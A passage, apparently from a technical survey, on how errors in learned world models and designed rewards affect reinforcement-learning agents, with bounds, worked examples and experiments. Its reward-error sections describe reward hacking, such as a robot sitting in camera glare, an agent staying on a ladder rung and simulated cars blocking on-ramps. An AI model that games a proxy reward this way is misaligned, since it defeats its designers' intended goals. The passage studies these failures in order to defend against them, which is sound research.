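At γ = 0.95, this is 380δ. With the simulator's 5% error (δ = 0.05), it is 19, and the value of any policy is at most 20.

Lobel and Parr point out that this argument counts the same probability more than once. Once an imagined run has parted from the real one, it can't part from it again, but the recursion charges another δ at every step regardless. They track the overlap instead, which is the share of probability that the two processes still place on the same states. At least a fraction 1 − δ of the overlap survives each step, so after t steps at least (1−δ)^t is left. Only the rest can earn a different reward, and the difference is at most 1. Adding up the discounted differences gives

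e ≤ Σ γ^t [1 − (1−δ)^t] = h(h−1)δ / (1 + (h−1)δ)

The new denominator keeps the bound below h, however bad the model is.

| Transition error δ | Older bound, γ = 0.95 | Tight bound, γ = 0.95 | Older bound, γ = 0.99 | Tight bound, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.01 | 3.8 | 3.2 | 99 | 50 |
| 0.05 | 19 | 9.7 | 495 | 83 |
| Largest possible value | 20 | 20 | 100 | 100 |

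Lobel and Parr give an example that reaches the new bound, so nobody can improve it without further assumptions. In the example, one state gives a reward of 1 at every step and another gives none. The agent stays in the rewarding state forever in the true environment, but in the model it moves to the other state with probability δ at each step and never returns. This has the same effect as lowering the discount factor from γ to γ(1−δ).

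The path beside the drop is a milder case because the agent receives the goal reward only once and no value exceeds 1. The same reasoning gives a bound of 0.487 instead of 9.7. The short path's value is 0.240 higher in the simulator than in the true environment, about half the bound.

### From one policy to the model's best policy

The lemma compares one policy in two processes, but a designer wants to know how much the model's best policy loses in the true environment. As with a single choice between estimated Q-values, two errors add up: the model may undervalue the truly best policy by up to e and overvalue its own best policy by up to e. This gives

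value loss ≤ 2h(h−1)δ / (1 + (h−1)δ)

At γ = 0.95 and δ = 0.01 this is 6.4, compared with 7.6 from the older lemma.

A small example shows that the doubling is nearly unavoidable. An agent earns 1 per step until it falls, and it has two gaits. The first never causes a fall, and the second causes one in 2% of steps. In the model, both gaits have a 1% risk of a fall per step. The transition error is only 0.01, but the gaits are identical in the model, so the agent may choose the second. Its return is then 5.5 lower than with the first. The best possible bound for this γ and δ therefore lies between 5.5 and 6.4.

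Overvaluing a bad policy is more likely to matter than undervaluing a good one. Planning searches all policies for the one with the highest value in the model, so it tends to select policies that the model overvalues. In the example of the drop, the model's value for the safe path was correct, and the whole loss came from overvaluing the short path.

### Why some policies always end up in the wrong order

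A bound on the size of the error does not establish whether the model ranks policies correctly. Two transition models with the same reward are exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that this holds on any set of policies that contains an open set, unless at least one of the models is trivial or the two are equivalent. A model is trivial if all policies in the set have the same value under it, and two models are equivalent if they rank all the policies in the set identically. A set contains an open set if, around some policy in it, every sufficiently small change to the action probabilities leads to another policy in the set.

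The proof starts from a policy that gives every action some probability and shifts those probabilities slightly. Under each model, some shifts raise the policy's value and others lower it. If the direction of steepest improvement differs between the models, then some shift raises the value under one and lowers it under the other. The models then rank the policy reached by a small step in that direction and the policy reached by a small step the opposite way in opposite orders. They can avoid such disagreements only if the directions coincide throughout the region around the starting policy. But a policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities, so if the directions coincide in one small region, they coincide everywhere, and the models rank all policies identically.

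Inverted pairs can occur even among good policies that a sensible training method might produce. The theorem still holds if the set contains only policies within some small distance of the best value, or only policies that are almost deterministic.

The value loss can be small even when the simulator mispredicts consequences. Suppose the designer improves the simulator so that it includes a 4% chance of falling, when the true chance is 5%. The short path now has a value of 0.398 in the simulator instead of its true 0.358. The safe path ranks first in both the simulator and the true environment, so the simulator's best policy is also the true best and the value loss is zero.

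Suppose the robot can also stay at home, which earns 0. One policy always takes the short path, and is worth 0.398 in the simulator but 0.358 in reality. Another takes the safe path on 78% of runs and otherwise stays at home, and is worth 0.380 in both. The simulator therefore ranks the second policy below the first, although the second is better in reality.

The simulator also ranks some pairs of near-optimal policies in the wrong order. Suppose one robot takes the safe path except on 4% of runs, when it takes the short one, and another takes the safe path except on 0.9% of runs, when it stays at home. The first robot has a true loss of 0.0052 but a loss of only 0.0036 in the simulator, while the second has a loss of 0.0044 in both. Choosing the robot with the lower simulated loss therefore adds 0.0008 to the true loss.

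The theorem proves only that some such pair exists. It gives no minimum difference in value between the two policies, and neither has to be the policy the agent ends up using. For an agent that plans optimally, the simulation lemma is more informative. It also helps a designer who uses a simulator to choose between half-trained policies, because the model ranks two policies correctly whenever their true values differ by more than 2e.

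The theorem doesn't apply when a designer compares a handful of fixed policies, because a finite set contains no open set. For rewards, mild conditions guarantee that an interesting pair without inversions exists on any finite set. The paper shows that those conditions are not enough for transition models. Its counterexample is a task with three policies whose ranking is the same under every possible transition model. The guarantee fails there only because the ranking never changes, which also rules out inversions, so the counterexample is less worrying than it sounds. It is an open question which conditions would guarantee an interesting pair of transition models on a finite set.

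### The safe horizon

Since tiny inversions do little harm, the same paper introduces a tolerance, ε. Two transition models are ε-exploitable if, for some pair of policies, one policy's value is higher than the other's by more than ε under the first model and lower by more than ε under the second.

The tight simulation lemma shows when this cannot happen. For an ε-exploitable pair, the two gaps add up to more than 2ε. The same sum equals the amount by which the models differ on one policy plus the amount by which they differ on the other, so it is at most 2e. If e ≤ ε, then, no pair is ε-exploitable. Solving e = ε for the effective horizon gives the longest horizon with this guarantee:

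H = [1 + ε + √((1−ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

With a transition error of δ = 0.01 and a tolerance of ε = 1, the safe horizon is (2 + 20)/2 = 11, which corresponds to a discount factor of about 0.91. Tightening the tolerance to 0.1 shortens the horizon to 3.7, while keeping it at 1 and reducing δ to 0.0001 lengthens the horizon to 101. The paper also gives an easier-to-remember rule, √(ε/δ), which never overestimates the safe horizon and gives 10 in the first case.

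Designers usually know the horizon of their task and want to know how accurate the model must be. For a tolerance of 1, rearranging the formula gives δ ≤ 1/(h−1)². Values grow with the horizon, so a fixed tolerance becomes stricter on longer tasks. A tolerance of 1% of the largest possible value gives δ ≤ 1/(99(h−1)), which tightens more slowly as the horizon grows.

| γ | Effective horizon | Largest δ for a tolerance of 1 | Largest δ for a tolerance of 1% of the largest value |
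|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 | 0.012 | 0.0011 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.0028 | 0.00053 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

These are demanding figures. At γ = 0.99, the model may misplace one part in ten thousand of the probability in any state.

The relaxed definition is not enough by itself to keep the value loss small. Suppose the model assigns values of 10.1 and 10 to two routes whose true values are 1 and 10. With a tolerance of 1, this pair doesn't count as exploitable, because the gap in the model is only 0.1. But an agent that plans in the model takes the first route and loses 9 in true value. The definition allows a large true gap whenever the gap in the model is small, and an optimiser will act on even the smallest gap.

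The horizon condition does bound the loss, because it is stricter than the definition. It ensures that the model's estimate of any policy's value is off by at most ε, so the model's best policy loses at most 2ε. For δ = 0.01 and a horizon of 11, the loss is at most 2 out of a possible 11. A designer should therefore check the horizon condition itself, because searching a simulator for large inversions and finding none would not give the same assurance.

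### Planning less far ahead

If a model is only trustworthy over a short horizon, one remedy is to plan with a lower discount factor than the one that defines the task. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, study this for models estimated from data. The agent's score still uses the task's discount factor, with effective horizon h_task, but the planner uses a lower one, with effective horizon h. Suppose the rewards are known and lie between 0 and 1, and the data contain n observations of each action in each state. Then with probability at least 1 − p,

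value loss ≤ (h_task − h) + 2h² √( ln(2SAΠ/p) / 2n )

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, and Π the number of policies that could be optimal at the planner's discount factor under some set of transition probabilities.

Planning less far ahead increases the first term, because the agent ignores later rewards, but reduces the second, partly through h² and partly through Π. At a discount factor of zero, only the immediate reward counts, so barring ties there is a single candidate policy, whatever the transitions. The number of candidates rises with the discount factor, and close to 1 it includes most of the possible policies on a logarithmic scale. With ten states and two actions, for example, it includes at least 256 of the 1,024. A lower discount factor therefore limits overfitting, because with fewer candidates the planner has fewer chances to pick a policy that looks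 good only because of noise in the data.

The bound is too loose to help choose a horizon. Lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.9 makes the first term 90 out of a possible 100. The experiments are more persuasive. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random MDPs with ten states, two actions and a task discount factor of 0.99. For each MDP, they drew 1,000 data sets at each of several sizes, from 5 to 50 short runs of random actions. On average, the planning discount factor that lost the least value was between 0.4 and 0.65, and it rose with the amount of data.

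They found the same pattern in a standard game of collecting rocks on a map, using a search program that samples possible futures from a correct simulator. The program did best at an intermediate search depth, and the best depth increased with the number of samples. To choose the discount factor in practice, they split the data, planned on one part and scored the policy on the rest. In the random MDPs, this method came close to the best fixed discount factor at every data size.

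But a shorter horizon would not have kept the robot away from the drop. In a simulator without slips, the ten-step path beats the fourteen-step path at every discount factor below 1, so the planner recommends the short path however far ahead it looks. A shorter horizon can even lead to a worse plan when the model is accurate. With the true 5% risk in the model, the safe path is better only if the planner's discount factor exceeds about 0.88, so planning at 0.85 would send the robot along the edge again. Jiang and colleagues' remedy addresses random errors from scarce data, which tend to shrink as data accumulate. It does not help with a hazard that the simulator leaves out.

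One refinement is to vary the planning horizon by state. In *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the agent learns how much model error accumulates around each state and plans further ahead where the model is accurate. In the paper's experiments, this agent learned significantly more efficiently than model-based and model-free alternatives.

### Getting the values right instead of the states

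The bounds so far treat every misprediction as equally serious, but some do no harm. Jamieson, in lecture slides on statistical reinforcement learning, states the simulation lemma as an exact equation:

Q^π − Q̂^π = γ (I − γP̂^π)⁻¹ (P − P̂) V^π

Here P and P̂ are the true and modelled transition probabilities, and Q̂^π gives the policy's Q-values in the model. The factor with the inverse sums discounted errors along a trajectory in the model. The model's mistakes affect the result only through (P − P̂)V^π, the error in the average value of the next state. Predicting the wrong state therefore adds no error to the Q-values if that state has the same value as the right one.

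Grimm and colleagues built on this idea in 2020 with the value equivalence principle. As *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* summarises it, two models are equivalent if they produce identical Bellman updates for a chosen class of policies and value functions. A Bellman update uses the values of next states to calculate the value of the present one. Equivalent models may differ in every other respect.

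A model can mispredict transitions and still have the right optimal policies, as long as it gives the correct average of V\* over the next states for every state and action. R + γP̂V\* then equals R + γPV\*, so the true optimal Q-values also satisfy the model's optimality equation. That equation has only one solution, so the model and the true environment have the same optimal Q-values and therefore the same optimal policies. The value loss is zero no matter how large δ is.

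If the averages are wrong by at most η, the model's optimal Q-values are wrong by at most γη/(1−γ), and the general result for agents that act on estimated Q-values gives

value loss ≤ 2γη/(1−γ)²

At γ = 0.95, this bound is 760η. It can be far tighter than the simulation lemma's bound when δ is large and the states that the model confuses have similar values.

The designer doesn't know V\* in advance, so the model has to match the true environment's averages for a family of value functions that probably includes V\*, or improve as the estimates of V\* improve.

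The other drawback matters more for reward design, because the match depends on the reward. Suppose a delivery robot leaves a lift through the left or right door with equal chance, but the model always predicts the left door. This error is harmless while both sides are worth 10. Then the designer notices glassware on the right and adds a penalty that lowers the value of that side to 2. The true average is now 6, but the model still gives 10, so it is a poor place to test the new reward. A designer who expects to revise the reward needs a model that predicts the states themselves, at least wherever a revision might make them differ in value.

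### Planning for the worst

Another approach is to accept that the model is wrong but make sure it never overestimates a policy's value. Kearns and Singh do this with a known-state model. A state counts as known once the agent has tried every action in it often enough. The model keeps the transitions between known states and replaces every transition to an unknown state with one to an extra state, where the agent stays forever and earns nothing. Rewards are never negative, so a policy's value in this model can't exceed its true value.

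When a model never overvalues a policy, the loss from following its best policy is at most the amount by which it undervalues the truly best one. Planning tends to select overvalued policies, but such a model has none. In the known-state model, this undervaluation is at most the probability that the truly best policy enters an unknown state, times the largest possible return. If that probability is 5% and the largest return is 20, the agent loses at most 1, plus any remaining error in the estimates for the known states.

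Kearns and Singh's agent also plans in a second version of the model, in which the unknown state gives the maximum reward and all other states give none. The best policy in that version leaves the known region quickly. They prove that either the cautious plan is already nearly optimal or the exploring plan has a good chance of reaching an unknown state and improving the model. An agent that can't risk exploring has only the cautious plan. MOReL, a 2020 method for learning from a fixed data set, uses a similar construction, with absorbing states wherever the learned model is too uncertain.

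Robust MDPs, which Iyengar and, separately, Nilim and El Ghaoui introduced in 2005, replace the single set of transition probabilities with a range. The planner looks for the policy whose worst value over that range is highest. Suppose the designer of the robot by the drop allows for a risk of 0 to 5% per step along the edge. In the worst case the short path is worth 0.358 and the safe one 0.488, so the robot takes the safe one. If the true risk is 1%, the short path is worth 0.541, and the robot gets 0.054 less by taking the safe one.

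The result depends on where the designer puts the uncertainty. Suppose the designer doesn't know which tiles are dangerous and allows for a 5% risk on all of them. The safe path has more steps, so its worst value falls to (0.95 × 0.95)¹⁴, or 0.238, and the robot goes along the edge after all. A range that stops at 1% fails in the same way if the true risk is 5%. Robust planning protects against mistakes that the designer has allowed for and located reasonably well, and a designer who never thought of slipping would have no reason to allow for it.

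### When the agent learns the reward model too

Some recent agents, such as Dreamer 3 and Dreamer 4, train a policy entirely on imagined runs, in which one learned model predicts the next state and another predicts the reward. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) separates the contributions of the two models.

The analysis treats states and actions as points in space and assumes that the true and learned dynamics are deterministic. The dynamics error ε_dyn is the largest distance between the predicted and actual next state, and ε_rew is the largest error in a predicted reward. The constant L_f limits how much a small difference in state or action can grow in one step, L_r limits how much such a difference can change the reward, and L_π limits how sharply the policy's action changes with the state.

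Follow a real run and an imagined one from the same start. At each step the model adds a new gap of at most ε_dyn between them, and multiplies the existing gap by at most K = L_f(1 + L_π). A gap in the state changes the reward by at most L_r(1 + L_π) times its size. Adding up the discounted effects gives

misjudgement of a policy ≤ h ε_rew + h · [γL_r(1 + L_π)/(1 − γK)] · ε_dyn

provided that γK is below 1. At γ = 0.95 the reward error has a coefficient of 20. The coefficient of the dynamics error depends heavily on K. With L_r = 1, L_π = 0.5 and L_f = 0.6, it is 197. Raising L_f to 0.68 takes it to 919, because K then exceeds 1 and gaps grow from step to step almost as fast as discounting shrinks them.

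This analysis does not cover the drop, because slipping is not deterministic and a centimetre at the edge can decide whether the robot falls, which makes K very large. Timor and colleagues leave open the case where γK is 1 or more. The bound also covers only policies with the stated L_π, so a designer who relies on it must prevent training from producing more abrupt ones.

The bound held in all 525 simulated configurations tested. It was about 65 times larger than the actual misjudgement in the median case, though the two were nearly equal in a few cases. It is therefore more useful for showing which quantities matter than for predicting the size of a loss.

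In a further experiment, Timor and colleagues measured how quickly reward and dynamics models improve with data. They built an artificial control task from two random neural networks, one for the dynamics and one for the reward, and trained networks of the same design to imitate them. The reward model's mean squared error fell roughly in proportion to N^−0.96, where N is the number of samples, while the dynamics model's fell only as N^−0.11. At those rates, halving the reward error takes about twice as much data, and halving the dynamics error takes about 550 times as much. The exponents will differ elsewhere, since this was a single artificial task in which the reward is one number and the next state consists of many. But if the gap is typical, errors in the dynamics will dominate once a project has a moderate amount of data.

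They also derive how to divide a budget between reward samples and dynamics samples. The best ratio depends on how much of the budget each kind of sample uses, the exponents, the remaining errors and the sensitivity constants. With the fitted exponents, the best number of dynamics samples grows as roughly the 1.8th power of the number of reward samples, so the share of the budget spent on dynamics should rise as the budget grows. The formula predicts the direction of this shift more reliably than its size. When they used worst-case sensitivity constants on one family of test problems, the predicted ratio was typically about 2,000 times too high.

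Reward samples often come from human judgements, which are noisy. For REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, Timor and colleagues show that noise with an average of zero doesn't change the expected direction of learning. It only adds variance, which shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of runs. If a designer reduces the noise by averaging independent judges, Timor and colleagues' bound is the same for many cheap judgements as for a few careful ones. If some noise remains however much the designer pays, cheap judgements are better.

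Unlike random error, a systematic error in the reward does not average out over more runs. If the judges consistently overrate some behaviour, the error shifts the expected direction of learning, and more runs only make the agent follow the gradient of the wrong reward more precisely.

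## What goes wrong when the designed reward is slightly off

Suppose the agent knows the true transitions exactly and only the reward is wrong. If the error is small in every state, it can do only limited damage.

### A small error everywhere

Let the designed reward R̂ lie within ε of the true reward R for every state and action. Any policy then collects a designed reward within ε of the true one at each step, so its designed value V̂ and true value V differ by at most ε/(1−γ). Write π\* for the truly best policy and π̂ for the best policy under the designed reward. Then

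V(π\*) ≤ V̂(π\*) + ε/(1−γ) ≤ V̂(π̂) + ε/(1−γ) ≤ V(π̂) + 2ε/(1−γ)

The middle step holds because no policy has a higher designed value than π̂. The value loss is therefore at most 2ε/(1−γ). *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) derives a bound on regret, another name for value loss, from the same two ingredients.

The loss can equal the bound. If two actions truly earn 0.51 and 0.49 and the designed reward gives both 0.50, ε is 0.01 and the agent may always pick the worse action. If it does, it loses 0.02 per step, or a discounted total of 0.4 at γ = 0.95.

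With rewards between 0 and 1, the loss is at most a fraction 2ε of the largest possible value. Unlike the fraction that can be lost to transition errors, this fraction doesn't grow with the horizon.

Keeping the best policy exactly the same requires more accuracy. In the four-room grid ROOM, the smallest action gap was 0.0009, so the reward must be accurate to about 0.00002 for the theorem to guarantee that every optimal choice stays the same.

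### A small error on average

Designers can rarely check the designed reward in every state, so they usually compare it with a more careful judgement in the states that an existing policy visits, and average the results.

Suppose a parcel-sorting robot earns a true reward of 1 for each step in which it places a parcel correctly, which it does 90% of the time. A camera supplies the designed reward. At one spot, glare makes the camera register a correct placement when there is none. The robot passes this spot once in 1,000 steps while sorting normally. The designed reward is wrong by 1 only at this spot, so its average error is 0.001 per step.

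A designer who used 0.001 as ε would expect to lose at most 0.04 at γ = 0.95. But a robot that stays in the glare gets a designed reward of 1 per step, more than the 0.9 it would get for working, while its true reward is 0. It loses 0.9 per step, or 18 in total. If the working robot placed almost every parcel correctly, the loss would approach 1 per step. The theorem is still correct, because its ε is the largest error, which here is 1. The bound on the loss is then 40, which is uninformative because the largest possible value is 20.

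Even measuring the average error can miss the problem. If visits to the glare are independent, a 1,000-step test has a 37% chance of containing none, and the measured error is then zero.

Keeping track of where the errors fall gives a sharper version of the proof:

value loss ≤ 1/(1−γ) × [ average of (R̂ − R) under π̂ + average of (R − R̂) under π\* ]

Both averages discount later steps. The designer needs to know how much too high the reward is for what the trained agent will do, and how much too low it is for what the best agent would do, but neither policy is available during the test. If both policies visit every state and action at most C times as often as the tested policy does, the loss is at most 2C/(1−γ) times the average absolute error. For the robot that stays in the glare, C is 1,000.

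Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, make the same objection to judging a learned reward by its accuracy on a test set. Optimising the reward changes which states the agent visits, and accuracy on the test set is weak evidence of accuracy in the new states.

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) proves that a low enough expected error on the data guarantees low regret. When the data cover every state and action, this follows from the uniform bound. If the rarest state-action pair makes up a share m of the data, the error there is at most the average error divided by m, so the value loss is at most 2/(m(1−γ)) times the average error. The required error can be very small, though. With 1,000 states and four actions, m is at most 1/4,000, so for this bound to guarantee a loss of at most 1 at γ = 0.95, the average error must be no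 more than about six millionths.

Their other theorem shows that, for any error limit above zero that the designer fixes in advance, there are realistic data distributions under which a reward within that limit can lead to high regret. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a bad policy's states and actions make up a smaller share of the data than the limit. If the designed reward is 1 wherever this policy goes and matches the true reward elsewhere, its average error stays below the limit. The bad policy then earns the maximum reward at every step, so it is optimal under the designed reward. Fluri and colleagues also show that similar problems persist when training penalises departures from a trusted policy.

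### Rewarding a means as if it were an end

Errors in rarely visited states can come from faulty cameras, but also from rewarding progress towards a goal as well as the goal itself. People often do this, and *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how badly it can turn out.

The example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state with a reward of 0. If it chooses "move" there, it reaches an instrumental goal with a small probability p and otherwise stays put. The instrumental goal has a reward of −1. From there the agent can stay or move on to the terminal goal, which has a large reward M and leads straight back to the common state. The score is the average reward per step as the horizon goes to infinity.

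The best policy always moves and earns p(M−1)/(1+2p) per step. Suppose the designed reward is correct except at the instrumental goal, where it gives M/20 instead of −1. The table shows the result for M = 20 and p = 0.01.

| Policy | True reward per step | Designed reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Always move | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Stay in the common state | 0 | 0 |
| Stay at the instrumental goal | −1 | 1 |

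The agent stays at the instrumental goal forever, which is the worst behaviour under the true reward. The terminal goal gives twenty times as much reward per visit, but each visit requires about a hundred steps in the common state. With a designed reward of M/20, the agent prefers to stay whenever p is below 1/19.

This outcome is consistent with the uniform bound, because the error that caused it is small only in comparison with M. At the instrumental goal the error is M/20 + 1, which is 2 here, so the bound allows a loss of 4 per step, and the actual loss is 1.19. An error of 2 is less than a tenth of the range of the rewards, but more than ten times what the best policy earns per step. The bound also implies that if the designed reward were within 0.59 of the true reward in every state, the agent could not prefer to stay at the instrumental goal. The average error would again be misleading,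 because the best policy spends only about 1% of its time at the instrumental goal, and a test on its behaviour would therefore give an average error of only 0.02.

The main theorem covers designed rewards that mix the true reward with the value of each state. A state's value is the extra future reward the agent can expect from it, compared with the agent's long-run average. In the example, the instrumental goal has almost as high a value as the terminal goal because the terminal goal is the next step. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed share of value in the mix, however small, the agent ends up earning −1 per step once M is large enough and p small enough. For M = 20 and p = 0.01, their formulas give a threshold share of about 6%.

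The error in the designed reward causes a loss here only when the agent's horizon is long enough. With discounting and the same designed reward, an agent at γ = 0.95 moves on from the instrumental goal, because the 20 it collects at the next step is worth more than a discounted stream of 1s. This agent follows the truly best policy and loses nothing. The preference switches at γ of about 0.959, an effective horizon of 24 steps. At γ = 0.99, an agent that starts at the instrumental goal stays there and loses about 137, because a farsighted agent gains more from a small reward that it can collect indefinitely.

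Adding a state's value to its reward gives the agent that bonus again at every step it stays there, whereas potential-based shaping gives no bonus for waiting.

This mixture can also arise when a program learns the reward from human choices. A common method shows people two short clips of behaviour and assumes they prefer the clip that contains more reward. If people also consider how promising the final position is, the learned reward includes that promise. Marklund and colleagues prove that with unlimited comparisons of single steps, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant. In their example, this learned reward makes staying at the instrumental goal optimal for every p below 1, provided M exceeds a threshold (about 1.01 at p = 0.01). With longer clips, the program learns a blend of reward and value.

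Marklund and colleagues see the same pattern in an earlier experiment by Ibarz and colleagues with learned rewards for Atari games. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to use a ladder to reach a key, but it stayed on the top rung. Completing the level ends the game, so the agent can't revisit that goal, but it can stay on the ladder indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues suspect that many environments are vulnerable to this failure if the highly rewarded states are hard to revisit and some states with high value but low reward are easy to revisit. Their theorem covers only the three-state example, though, and they leave a general version to future work.

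Using the exact optimal advantage as the reward puts value into the reward without changing the optimal policies. An action's optimal advantage is its Q-value minus that of the best action, which is the same as the shortfall penalty from the discussion of merged states. But Marklund and colleagues report that when Knox and colleagues (2024) tested learned rewards that only approximated the advantage, agents trained on them did poorly in a set of episodic tasks.

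### Preserving the best policy or the whole ranking

The results so far concern the policy the agent finally adopts, but the ranking test Skalse and colleagues proposed in 2022 covers every pair of policies.

Their proofs use the fact that, with fixed transitions, a policy's value is a weighted sum of the rewards. The weights are the policy's visit counts, the discounted number of times it takes each action in each state. So each policy is a point in a space of visit counts, and a reward ranks these points by how far they lie in one direction. If two rewards have different directions, any region with nonzero volume contains two points that they rank in opposite orders.

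This gives the first theorem, that two rewards that each distinguish between some policies are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically. Like its counterpart for transition models, the theorem holds on any set of policies that contains an open set, so it still applies when we consider only near-optimal policies.

The second theorem is more encouraging, and applies to finite sets of policies. For any reward, there is another that still distinguishes between some policies and ranks them differently from the first, but never reverses the order of a pair. It can be found by gradually turning the first reward's direction toward its opposite. Some pair has to tie before any pair can change order, so the reward at the first tie has lost a distinction without reversing anything.

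The original statement required only that at least two policies have different visit counts. In May 2026, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrected this to require that the visit counts not all lie on one line. If they do, creating one tie makes every policy tie, and the new reward distinguishes nothing. A set of two policies is the simplest counterexample to the original version, because any reward that distinguishes between them either agrees with the true ranking or reverses it. With three policies that each clean one room and have true values of 1, 1.5 and 3, a designer can let the first two tie and keep the third ahead. The correction is minor, since most sets of three or more policies meet the condition.

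As with the cleaning robot, a designed reward can be hackable and still have the same best policy as the true reward. In the three-state example, a designed reward of 0.1 at the instrumental goal causes no value loss, because moving at every opportunity is still best. It is hackable because it ranks staying at the instrumental goal above staying in the common state, the reverse of their order under the true reward.

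The uniform bound limits how serious such reversals can be. If the reward error is at most ε everywhere, two policies whose true values differ by more than 2ε/(1−γ) always keep their order. Skalse and colleagues suggest a similar relaxation of their definition, which would count a reversal only if the true values differ by more than some tolerance. They call the definition "arguably too strict", partly because it also counts policies that the agent is very unlikely to find, and they note that hackability doesn't guarantee hacking.

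Still, the ranking matters during training. If a reward ranks simple policies correctly but complex ones wrongly, the true score rises at first, which gives the designer confidence, then falls once the agent becomes skilled enough to find the complex policies.

### Distances that account for behaviour

Comparing two reward functions directly can be misleading, even if the comparison covers every state. Doubling a reward changes its numerical values without changing any agent's preferences. A tiny reward and its negative are almost equal numerically but rank all policies in opposite orders.

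A STARC distance removes the irrelevant differences before it measures anything. It first replaces each reward with a standard form, for example

c(R)(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γV^π(s′) ] − V^π(s)

Here π is any fixed policy, such as choosing actions at random, V^π is its value under R, and the average runs over next states s′. This step cancels any potential-based shaping. The next step divides the result by its overall size, which cancels any scaling, and the last measures the distance between the two standardised rewards. *STARC* proves that

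value loss ≤ U × (best true value − worst true value) × distance

where U is a constant for the environment. The bound covers any change from one policy to another that the designed reward doesn't score lower, so it also protects agents that stop training early. A matching lower bound shows that a large distance always allows a large loss for some such change. The distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies identically.

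*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) uses a distance between rewards that runs from 0 to 1. Two rewards rank policies in almost the same order if their distance is near 0, and in almost the opposite order if it is near 1. Nearly all pairs of rewards are about 0.5 apart, so a reward at a distance of 0.4 from the true one is little better than a reward chosen at random.

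When a reward is designed on a simplified model, the designer has to compute its distance from the true reward using the true environment's transitions. In the earlier example of the robot at the locked door, the designer averaged the shaping term over the next states that the model predicted. The distance between that reward and the true one is zero when calculated with the model's transitions, yet the reward made the robot push the door forever in the true environment. A program can compute the distance with the true transitions by sampling steps from the true environment, without knowing the probabilities.

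Earlier distances have weaker guarantees. EPIC, from *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020), does not use the transitions. Its regret bound scales with the size of the rewards, which can be far larger than the difference between the best and worst policies. In the three-state example, the largest reward is 20, but all policies are within 1.19 of each other per step.

DARD, from *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022), uses the environment's transitions to avoid evaluating a learned reward far outside its training data. It has no proven regret bound, and it has been reported to work in environments where the transitions change little between evaluation and deployment. If a designer expects the dynamics to change, a DARD score from the simulator is therefore weak evidence. In *STARC*, Skalse and colleagues show that rewards for impossible transitions can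 affect DARD. In their example, a cycle of three states, two rewards agree on every step the agent can take, but the DARD distance between them is above zero.

One experiment compared measures of the difference between rewards on 49,152 pairs of rewards in random MDPs with 32 states, four actions and γ = 0.95. The correlation with the actual regret of optimal policies was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a STARC distance of the same form. Measuring size differently raised the STARC figure to 0.873.

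In a continuous task with a simulated robot arm, the distance between rewards had to be estimated by sampling. Two rewards that differed only by shaping had an estimated distance of 0.90, although their true distance was 0. The estimated distance from the true reward was 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negated reward. The estimates ranked the rewards correctly, but noise inflated all of them. Such an estimate can help a designer choose among several candidate rewards, but it is of little use for certifying that one of them is safe.

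### Staying close to a trusted policy

Another response is to keep the agent in familiar situations, because the designed reward is reliable only there. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) start from a trusted base policy, such as a model of ordinary human driving. They require only that the designed and true rewards have a positive correlation r over the states and actions this policy visits, and allow them to differ by any amount elsewhere. By their definition, reward hacking occurs when optimising the designed reward produces a lower true reward than the base policy earns.

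Their main theorem bounds the change in true reward when the agent moves from the base policy to a new one:

true gain/σ ≥ (1/r) × [ designed gain/σ̂ − √((1−r²) χ²) ]

The gains are per step, and σ and σ̂ are the standard deviations of the true and designed rewards under the base policy. The χ² term measures how much the new policy's visits differ from the base policy's. Each state-action pair has a ratio, which is the new policy's share of visits to that pair divided by the base policy's share. The χ² term is the average of this ratio over the new policy's visits, minus 1. The theorem applies only if the base policy also visits every state-action pair that the new policy visits.

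In the sorting example, the working robot is the base policy. The correlation is high, at 0.994, but a robot that stays in the glare visits that spot 1,000 times as often as the working robot, so χ² is 999. The designed reward rises by 0.33 standard deviations, while the second term in the theorem's bound is 3.33. The theorem therefore guarantees only that the true reward falls by no more than 0.905 per step, and the actual fall is 0.9.

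This suggests training the agent to maximise

designed reward − σ̂ √(1−r²) × √χ²

For each extra 1% of its time that the robot spends in the glare, it gains about 0.001 in designed reward but incurs a penalty of about 0.01, so it keeps sorting parcels.

Developers of language models already use a similar penalty, but it measures changes in action choices by KL divergence, which grows only with the logarithm of the ratio. For the robot in the glare, the KL divergence between the two patterns of visits is only 6.9. Small changes in action choices can also add up over a long run. In a simulator of diabetes patients, a policy that tended to give slightly less insulin at each step ended with glucose levels far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, in general, almost no penalty on action choices alone can guarantee a limit on the loss.

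They tested both kinds of penalty in five environments. In the traffic simulator, for instance, the designed reward was average speed and the true reward was based on commuting time. Without a penalty, the autonomous cars blocked the on-ramps, which let highway traffic flow freely. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, at whichever penalty strength worked best. Higher is better. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

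| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Language model | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Designed reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| χ² penalty on visits | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 | 9.17 |
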